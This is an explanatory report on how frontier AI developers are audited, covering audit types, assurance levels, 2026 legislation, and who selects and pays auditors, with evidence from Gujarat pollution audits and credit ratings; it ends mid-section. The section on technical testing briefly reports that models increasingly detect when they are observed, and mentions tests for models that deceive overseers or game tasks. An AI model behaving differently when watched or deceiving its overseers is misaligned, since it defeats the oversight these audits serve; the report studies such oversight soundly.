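# Independence and division of mandates in audits of AI developers and their contractors

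## What an audit of an AI developer is and who carries it out

An audit of an AI developer is an outside body's examination of the company against a stated standard, ending in a signed opinion. The developers covered here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each company has published a safety framework, its own set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company keeps those rules. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, wrote in January that developers test their own models and publish some of the results, that nobody obliges them to test or report to any particular standard, and that customers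 and governments have to take the results on trust.

Every audit has three parties. The developer gives access to its models and records, the auditor examines them and takes responsibility for the opinion, and a third party relies on that opinion without being able to check it. The third party may be a bank buying a model, an insurer setting a premium, an investor, a regulator, or people who bought nothing but could still be harmed. Without a third party there would be little need for an audit, because a developer that only wanted to learn its own weaknesses could hire a consultant and keep the report private.

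How much confidence an audit opinion must provide depends on who relies on it. A government checking a rival's promise needs more than a buyer choosing between two products. People also tend to read more assurance into an audit than the auditor gave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for audits of AI developers so far, points to an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. People seem at least as likely to misread a safety audit in this way, since few readers will know what the auditor was able to examine.

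### Testing a model and auditing a company

Evaluations and audits are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator becomes an auditor only when it gives an opinion on the company and is accountable for that opinion.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies what models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Such a test yields a finding about one model under the test's conditions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another nonprofit, came closer to an audit when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, because it was examining the company's own assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level of a scale they propose, but they also hold that auditing in their full sense "does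 not yet exist".

The difference matters because a correct finding about a model can give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the flagship product, find it well controlled, and never see an internal research model with wider permissions. The developer may also switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the test, which changes the risk the same model carries. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window runs inside software that lets it chain many actions together over a long period. And a company with a well-defended public service may keep its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, somewhere less secure. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor examined.

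For these reasons they want auditors to look at the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and its governance, meaning who decides what and on what evidence. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but an audit this broad is far more expensive and intrusive than a test, and so far developers have mostly bought tests.

### Four questions for an outside body

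An outside body may face any of four questions, and a good answer to one carries little information about the others.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its safety framework. The developer (or a legislature) has already written the standard, and most of the evidence is in records of which tests the staff ran before a release, what the results were, and who approved the release and when. An auditor can reach a fairly firm conclusion if the records are complete.

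A company can fully comply with a weak framework, so somebody has to judge separately, in an adequacy assessment, whether the framework is good enough. The standard for adequacy is much less settled than the standard for compliance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of frontier developers, contains one attempt. Under its definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An assessor applying that standard would have to weigh hoped-for benefits against improbable disasters, so two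 competent assessors could disagree about the same evidence without either making an error.

Technical testing measures what a model can do. The evaluator sets tasks in areas such as hacking or biology, or builds scenarios in which a model might lie or exceed its instructions, and then analyses the responses. The weak point is inferring from these results how the model will behave outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, called it very difficult to make results informative beyond the test settings. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that models increasingly detect when they are being observed, which undermines tests of how they behave unobserved. Mallen nonetheless thought that tests had produced fairly strong evidence on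 at least one point, that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal of their own.

A financial audit checks whether a developer's accounts are true. It is much the oldest of the four kinds of audit, with mature standards and a profession to apply them. It matters for safety because the duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development, so a misstated figure could put a company outside the law's scope. Kahn also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. If they did, investors would have their own reasons to ask what a safety failure might cost.

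### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor's opinion is useful to outsiders only if the auditor was free to reach a different one. Accountants, who have the longest experience with this problem, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact means that the auditor weighs the evidence without bias and reports the result, whatever the consequences. Independence in appearance means that the auditor has no ties that would lead a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances to doubt this impartiality.

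Rules on independence mostly deal with an auditor's ties to the developer, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. But ties don't always predict how an auditor will judge. An auditor with shares in a developer might still judge it harshly, and an auditor with no shares, fees or friends there might be lenient because it hopes for access to the next model.

METR discloses that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. This removes the most obvious reason to doubt its independence. However, NPR quotes a report in which METR stated that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial". METR also disclosed that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with staff of AI companies. A reasonable outsider could hesitate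 over these ties, but they are not evidence that METR's findings were biased, and an organisation that discloses them is probably easier to trust than one that stays silent. Readers of a METR report have little help in judging such ties, because no common rule sets out which ones are acceptable.

### Who does the work now

Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman is chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for laws on private verification bodies.

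The best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and has begun to review developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. SecureBio covers biology, Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems, and Transluce researches AI systems and their evaluation. Developers also employ commercial firms to test their models, Kahn notes. Consultancies became involved later. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work as embedded evaluators, with access much like that of Anthropic's own employees.

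Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems which the developers then fixed. They nevertheless argue against leaving audits mainly to governments, because most governments struggle to hire the necessary experts and keep up with the technology, and because it may be unwise to concentrate all oversight in one institution. They propose private auditors under public supervision, roughly as with company accounts. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other bodies that could expect to receive some of this work, which is a reason to examine the argument on its merits but does not refute it.

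Miles Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not plan to conduct any. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting and testing firms could move into the business, and that a good team might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm and a safety nonprofit, perhaps with an academic. But people who know enough about frontier models have often worked for the companies that train them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had dealings with the industry. For some years, it may therefore be hard to find auditors who are both competent and strictly separate from the developers.

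### How much an audit can assure

Two audits with favourable opinions can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor uses the model through the same kind of software interface as customers, but can try several versions and switch safety filters on and off. The auditor also reads a limited set of internal documents, talks to key staff, and otherwise accepts the company's written statements. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a policy and its supporting paperwork, but not a training run that the company never mentioned. The paper's rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

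An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, compares records of decisions with the written policy, interviews staff across several departments, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. This should catch negligence and selective reporting of favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

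The higher levels gradually drop that assumption. AAL-3, high assurance, requires an engagement of several years, paid for by someone other than the developer, in which auditors have full access to every model, including its internal workings, and authority to examine any decision. AAL-4, very high assurance, adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the computing hardware and several separately selected audit teams, to provide enough confidence to support a treaty between states that distrust each other. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

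They placed the peak of current practice at AAL-1, recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries. Most evaluators work below that peak, and at the end of 2025 most had only the access of an ordinary user. SecureBio had early access for its test of Astra, but according to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four. The voluntary standard AEF-1 says 20 or more are often necessary, and on time alone the test fell short even of AAL-1. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work because of the short time.

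### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, noted on 2 December. What it has is a promise. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers:

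1. The company maintains internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

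Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. The third layer is the important one for audits, but its requirements are loose. A company may choose either an auditor or an evaluator, with any qualifications, and need not publish the findings. The review is also close to a compliance check, so an external body could report that every control works as intended without considering whether the controls are strong enough.

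The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with more duties for larger developers. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates, over the preceding 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if revenue was above $5 billion and spending was at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers, to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below.

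California has instead organised the supply of auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expects the bills to be a first step towards a system with more mandatory audits.

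It is less clear whether Illinois and New York require audits of compliance. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act among the state frontier safety laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors targeted with its limit on state rules. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). In the week of the Accord, NPR reported that no law yet mandates third-party evaluations, but that statement is about testing and does not settle whether either state requires a compliance audit.

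The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, goes a little further. Kahn reports that under the Code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access. The Act's separate rule on conformity assessments for uses such as loan decisions covers the product in that use, not the developer's safety framework.

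| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Duty to undergo an audit | On whom, and from when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | None in law; a pledge to use an external auditor or evaluator | Six signatory companies; no legal duty at any date | National Law Review |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill under revision; not law | Proposed: yearly compliance audit, plus IVO assessment for the top tier | Large and very large developers; compliance audit from one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | Office of Rep. Trahan; U.S. House of Representatives |
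| California SB 813 | Signed | None | No one | CIO Dive |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | None; sets up a registry of auditors | No one | CIO Dive |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Office of Rep. Trahan |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Mondaq |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is guidance | None; the Code provides for evaluators' access | Access: developers of models with systemic risk; no audit date | NPR; Kahn |

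The known changes to H.R. 9925 since its introduction on 23 July 2026 are in its drafting. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the introduction and the referral to two House committees. A week later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would extend audits to AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican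 co-author, Jay Obernolte.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is drafting a competing testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though the scope and timing are uncertain while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If H.R. 9925 has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

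## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer normally chooses its outside auditor, agrees the fee, and decides afterwards whether to hire that auditor again. Each of these powers can bias the auditor's opinion in the developer's favour, even if there is no bribe and the auditor doesn't think of itself as dishonest.

Auditors differ in strictness wherever a standard calls for judgement, and a developer that wants a quick, favourable opinion will tend to hire a lenient one. The opinions that reach the public will therefore be more favourable than the average auditor's, even if every auditor gives its honest view. Over time, lenient firms take business from strict ones.

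A low fee pays for fewer days of testing and fewer interviews, and an auditor that examines less will usually find less. A developer can therefore limit an audit through the fee, without forbidding any line of inquiry.

The prospect of renewing its contract influences an auditor most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a developer ran a required test late, on a slightly different version of the model. The auditor could call this a breach or a technicality, and if it hopes to be rehired, it has a reason to call it a technicality. If it does, and the same thing happens the next year, the auditor has another reason to be lenient, because a harsher reading would cast doubt on its earlier opinion. Bans on contingent fees, which are payments that depend on what the audit finds, do not remove this pressure, because an auditor paid a flat fee can still lose the next year's fee if the client dislikes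 its findings.

The possibility of dismissal puts pressure on an auditor during an audit. If management can end the contract early, the auditor may never issue an opinion, and outsiders may never learn that an audit began.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer and expects the work to last five more years, so the client is worth $2 million to it, ignoring interest. This year the auditor discovers that the developer skipped tests that its safety framework required. If the auditor reports this, it expects the chance of losing the client to rise from 10% to 70%. If it signs a clean opinion instead, it expects a 5% chance that a whistleblower or regulator will expose the falsehood, which would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost business.

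Let *V* be the value of the client's future business, *q* the added chance of losing it after an adverse report, *p* the chance of exposure after a false report, and *C* the cost of exposure. An auditor that cared only about money would sign the false opinion whenever

*q* × *V* > *p* × *C*

Here the left side is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million, and the right side is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000. Honesty would cost the auditor $700,000 in expected profit. It would become the more profitable choice if the chance of exposure rose above 12%, or if the cost of exposure rose above $24 million. Most auditors also have consciences and professional pride, so the inequality measures the financial pressure on them and does not predict what any one of them will do.

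More checking helps, but perhaps less than it first seems. If a regulator's spot checks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, a false report would have an expected cost of $2 million, and the auditor would lose money by issuing one. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each can see how the auditor treated the others. Suppose the other developers' business is worth another $4 million to the auditor, and an adverse report lowers its chance of winning that business by 25 percentage points. The auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly then rises by $1 million to $2.2 million, which makes the false report profitable again.

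If an outside body assigns and pays the auditor, and no developer has any say in the auditor's future work, *q* falls to zero for all of them. Even at the original 5% chance of exposure, a false opinion then has an expected cost of $500,000 and no benefit.

Even when the developer doesn't choose the auditor, the auditor may still be tempted in two ways. The developer could offer a consulting contract or another side benefit, and any offer worth more than $500,000 would outweigh the risk. The auditor could also save money by skipping the work. If proper testing costs $300,000 and the chance of exposure is only 2%, an auditor who signs off without testing gains $100,000 on average. Taking the choice away from the client therefore works best when somebody also checks the auditor.

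The same reasoning applies to a nonprofit that accepts no fee, such as METR. Here *V* is the value of access to the next model.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes alter auditors' behaviour comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid themselves.

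That scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in a bill on AI. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor whose reports were inaccurate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average (about $480 at the time), so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

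The researchers took the eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. After they removed plants that turned out not to be subject to the scheme, 473 remained, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The research team randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
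2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen, but not when or where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

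Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports in both groups with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The repeat measurements found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that auditors chose figures that would pass without attracting attention.

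The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where repeat measurements found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues relate the result to earlier psychological work suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, though in Gujarat, at least, a change of incentives overcame most of the bias.

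Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. It dropped to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine. The plants presumably responded because the regulator acted on gross violations. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the water or electricity of roughly one plant in ten. Accurate audits would probably have achieved less without that enforcement.

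The experiment shows that the whole package caused these effects, but not how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher flat fee or the repeat measurements each contributed, because each plant got either all of them or none. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests a separate effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison and some other change could have contributed.

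Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform need one another. If a pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. Repeat measurements alone are weak because auditors known to be lenient still win work, and without repeat measurements, side payments can easily undermine higher pay. Random assignment alone does little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

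J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator kept random assignment of auditors, requiring it in new guidelines in 2015. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the revised scheme cited the study's findings.

How far the result applies to AI depends on the question the auditor has to answer. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later with the same instruments, and a large discrepancy is good evidence that the first reading was wrong. A second team can check a developer's test results in a similar way if it can run the same tests on the same version of the model. Judgements of adequacy are much harder to check this way because competent assessors can disagree about them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while far fewer bodies could examine a frontier AI developer. The researchers also raised the money for the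 pool themselves, so the experiment did not test what happens when the audited industry funds the pool and can argue over its budget.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a debt is to be repaid. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl uses these agencies as a warning about AI audits. When an employee at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the highest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but an agency that refused a grade lost market share immediately, whereas penalties for false grades came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. In terms of the inequality, an agency stood to lose more from an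 honest grade than from a false one.

Shopping of this kind can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Imagine three honest agencies, each with a 30% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security the top rating. If an outside body assigns one of them, the chance of an undeserved top rating is 30%. If the bank can ask all three and use the highest rating, the chance is 66%, assuming the agencies' mistakes are independent.

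Duflo and colleagues point to two studies that found signs of commercial pressure in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuer of the debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

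Both findings fit the claim that agencies favoured the clients who paid them. They are less direct evidence that banks shopped for ratings, because they show ratings moving with commercial interest but don't show a bank leaving a strict agency for a lenient one. Scholl's account that the market worked this way is widely shared, but it is an assertion.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. An agency that already has its fee loses less by giving the current deal a low rating. But the bank still chooses who rates its next deal, so the agreement left most of the pressure to keep the bank's business in place.

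### Arrangements proposed for AI developers

The proposals for AI differ in who selects the auditor and where the money comes from.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | The developer's management | The developer |
| Board committee hires | Independent directors | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers compete | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer |
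| Pool pays and assigns | A pool administrator or government agency | Developers jointly, perhaps with public money |
| Insurer commissions the check | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premium |
| Public body audits | No one; the law names the body | Taxpayers or industry fees |

**The developer hires the auditor.** This is the simplest arrangement, and it lets a developer pick people who know its systems and start quickly. But it carries every bias described at the start of this section. Management can punish an unwelcome finding by replacing the auditor without anyone else's approval, and can do so quietly because companies change suppliers for many reasons. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* attributes to OpenAI a proposal that developers retain their own outside auditor, and calls it the weakest of the three plans it compares. Fathom campaigns for a rival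 model, but its criticism seems right here.

An independent board committee, made up of directors who do not run the company, could appoint the auditor, set the fee and decide on renewal. The White House Accord gives such a committee only oversight of auditors' reports. If the committee hires the auditor, management can no longer dismiss the auditor, but it can still make the work harder by delaying documents or complaining to the directors. The committee itself can also punish the auditor for a finding it dislikes.

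The new bias arises because directors answer to shareholders. In a financial audit, this gives directors a good reason to want the truth, since shareholders are among those who lose money when the accounts are false. In a safety audit, much of the possible harm falls on people who own no shares, so directors might sincerely want to know about dangers to the company but be much less interested in a report on dangers to everyone else.

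*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to secure them. These regulators would compete for business from companies, which would have to buy the services of one of them. They could write rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations, and government would audit them against the required outcomes. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce new oversight tools that they think governments are unlikely to build, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. They accept that the model will not suit all circumstances.

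Fathom is campaigning for a related idea, licensed IVOs. In the basic version, which Fathom describes as voluntary, a developer that passes gets a trusted signal and some legal clarity. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. Even under the compulsory version in the FRONTIER Act, the developer would typically select and pay its own IVO.

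Fathom's Andrew Freedman argues for the market partly on political grounds. In Scholl's account of his argument, verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" about a system from the "coercive choices" that politicians make about it. Freedman and Hadfield add in Fortune (2026) that most people who understand frontier safety work for the developers, and that a paid market for verification could draw engineers, security researchers and auditors into independent bodies. Insurers, which now lack a trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic risks, could then rely on those bodies' findings.

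Scholl does not think the facts will stay insulated from politics, and gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested. The more serious objection is that a verifier that wants clients will apply the least that the government demands and compete on speed and cost, because, as Scholl puts it, "Anything else is bad business." Customers may not demand stricter verification either. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because a fire could harm the buyer, but a buyer of AI services may bear little of the harm and may prefer a verifier that does not slow down new features. Scholl adds that Fathom's verifier, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, has no meaningful penalty short of refusing to certify, which cuts off its own revenue.

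In this market, a developer can punish a verifier by taking its business to another licensed body, and the government can punish it by withdrawing its licence. The design depends on the threat of losing the licence being stronger than the threat of losing a client, and therefore on whether the government can tell a good verifier from a lax one.

Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraudulent transactions and accidents involving self-driving cars, which happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for that. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year under a strict verifier and a 0.5% chance under a lax one. After ten years, the strict verifier would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 95% chance. The government could not distinguish them by results and would have to inspect their work. Fathom seems to concede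 part of this, since it says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification for ordinary harms "more naturally" than compulsory checks for catastrophic ones.

**A pool pays and assigns auditors.** Scholl mentions random assignment as part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in the IVO model. Losing that competition would be a real drawback, but random assignment and competition may conflict less than Scholl suggests. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors who could not compete for clients still competed for bonuses based on accuracy.

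In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar scheme to prevent "evaluator shopping". Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would compete for the agency's approval, so the scheme's success would depend on the quality of the ratings. Rating an evaluator's reasoning is also much less objective than comparing two pollution readings.

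Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them to developers are separate reforms. In its framework, Anthropic would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, but it only suggests a common industry fund as one possible safeguard and says agencies "could" assign evaluators at random. A developer could therefore comply with such a law while still choosing its evaluator, even if a fund paid. Duflo and colleagues expected that firms would keep shopping for auditors if auditors were paid centrally but firms still chose them.

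When a pool pays auditors and assigns them to developers, no single developer can punish an auditor. The pool's administrator still can, by lowering the auditor's rating or leaving it out of the next draw, and developers could act together if they control the pool's budget. Auditors are then biased towards what the administrator wants, which may be rigour or an absence of complaints from the companies that fund the pool. A small market also limits how random the assignment can be. If only three bodies can examine a frontier developer and one employs people who recently left that company, only two are left to draw from.

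**A liability insurer commissions the check.** The *AI Frontiers* essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects to independent verification organizations (IVOs) because the developer would select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that accepts a lenient report has to pay for the mistake with its own capital. The insurer therefore usually has a financial reason to want an accurate report, and it can punish the auditor. The developer can no longer dismiss the auditor, but it can look for another insurer, and one that underestimates the risk may offer a lower premium.

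An essay from LawAI argues that insurers can also correct for harms that their customers ignore. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours become safer too. A company that insures the whole street gets much more of the benefit, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged brick construction and spread fire-prevention practices.

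The weakness is that an insurer cares about insured losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion for an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. An audit that lowers the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1% saves the insurer $1 million a year in expected claims and society $100 million a year in expected damage. If the audit costs $3 million, the insurer will not buy it. Having insurers pay therefore introduces a new bias towards moderate, insurable harms and away from the catastrophes that safety frameworks mostly address. An insurer also has no particular reason to publish what it learns. *Transformer* notes that insurers gain from wider adoption of AI because it opens a new market for them.

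Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory AI Disaster Insurance Program that would charge developers above a computing threshold a risk-priced fee for each training run. Trout recommends tying the fee to the amount of computing used. A fee based on computing alone would need little auditing, but it would not reward developers for better safeguards.

Insurers may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are cautious partly because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature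 and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers make customers reduce risk as well as price it. If AI insurance followed the same path, developers would pay premiums without being closely examined.

Insurers may still help create demand for audits that other bodies carry out. Miles Brundage of AVERI told Kahn that insurance was one mechanism that could lead developers to hire independent auditors. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if developers did so.

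**A public body audits.** Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to examine each covered developer from the outset, testing its models and judging both compliance and adequacy. Accredited private verifiers might later supplement this work, but only the government would impose binding consequences. Anthropic also says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the independent evaluator's work and might eventually replace outside evaluators.

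A developer cannot dismiss a public auditor, but ministers and legislators can punish one by cutting its budget or replacing its head, and a developer with political friends may persuade them to do so. Public auditing also introduces political biases. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset may not welcome an adverse finding, while officials who fear blame for an accident may be too cautious.

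Governments have taken very different approaches to auditing in other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight of them in the United States. They cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms (the one European case), and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

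Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves in audits that Stein and colleagues call critical. An audit is more critical when the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive and the company's claims are expensive to verify. Public bodies also tended to do more in concentrated markets, since a regulator can examine a handful of large firms itself but not thousands of makers of radio equipment.

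From this pattern they derive three steps for deciding who should audit:

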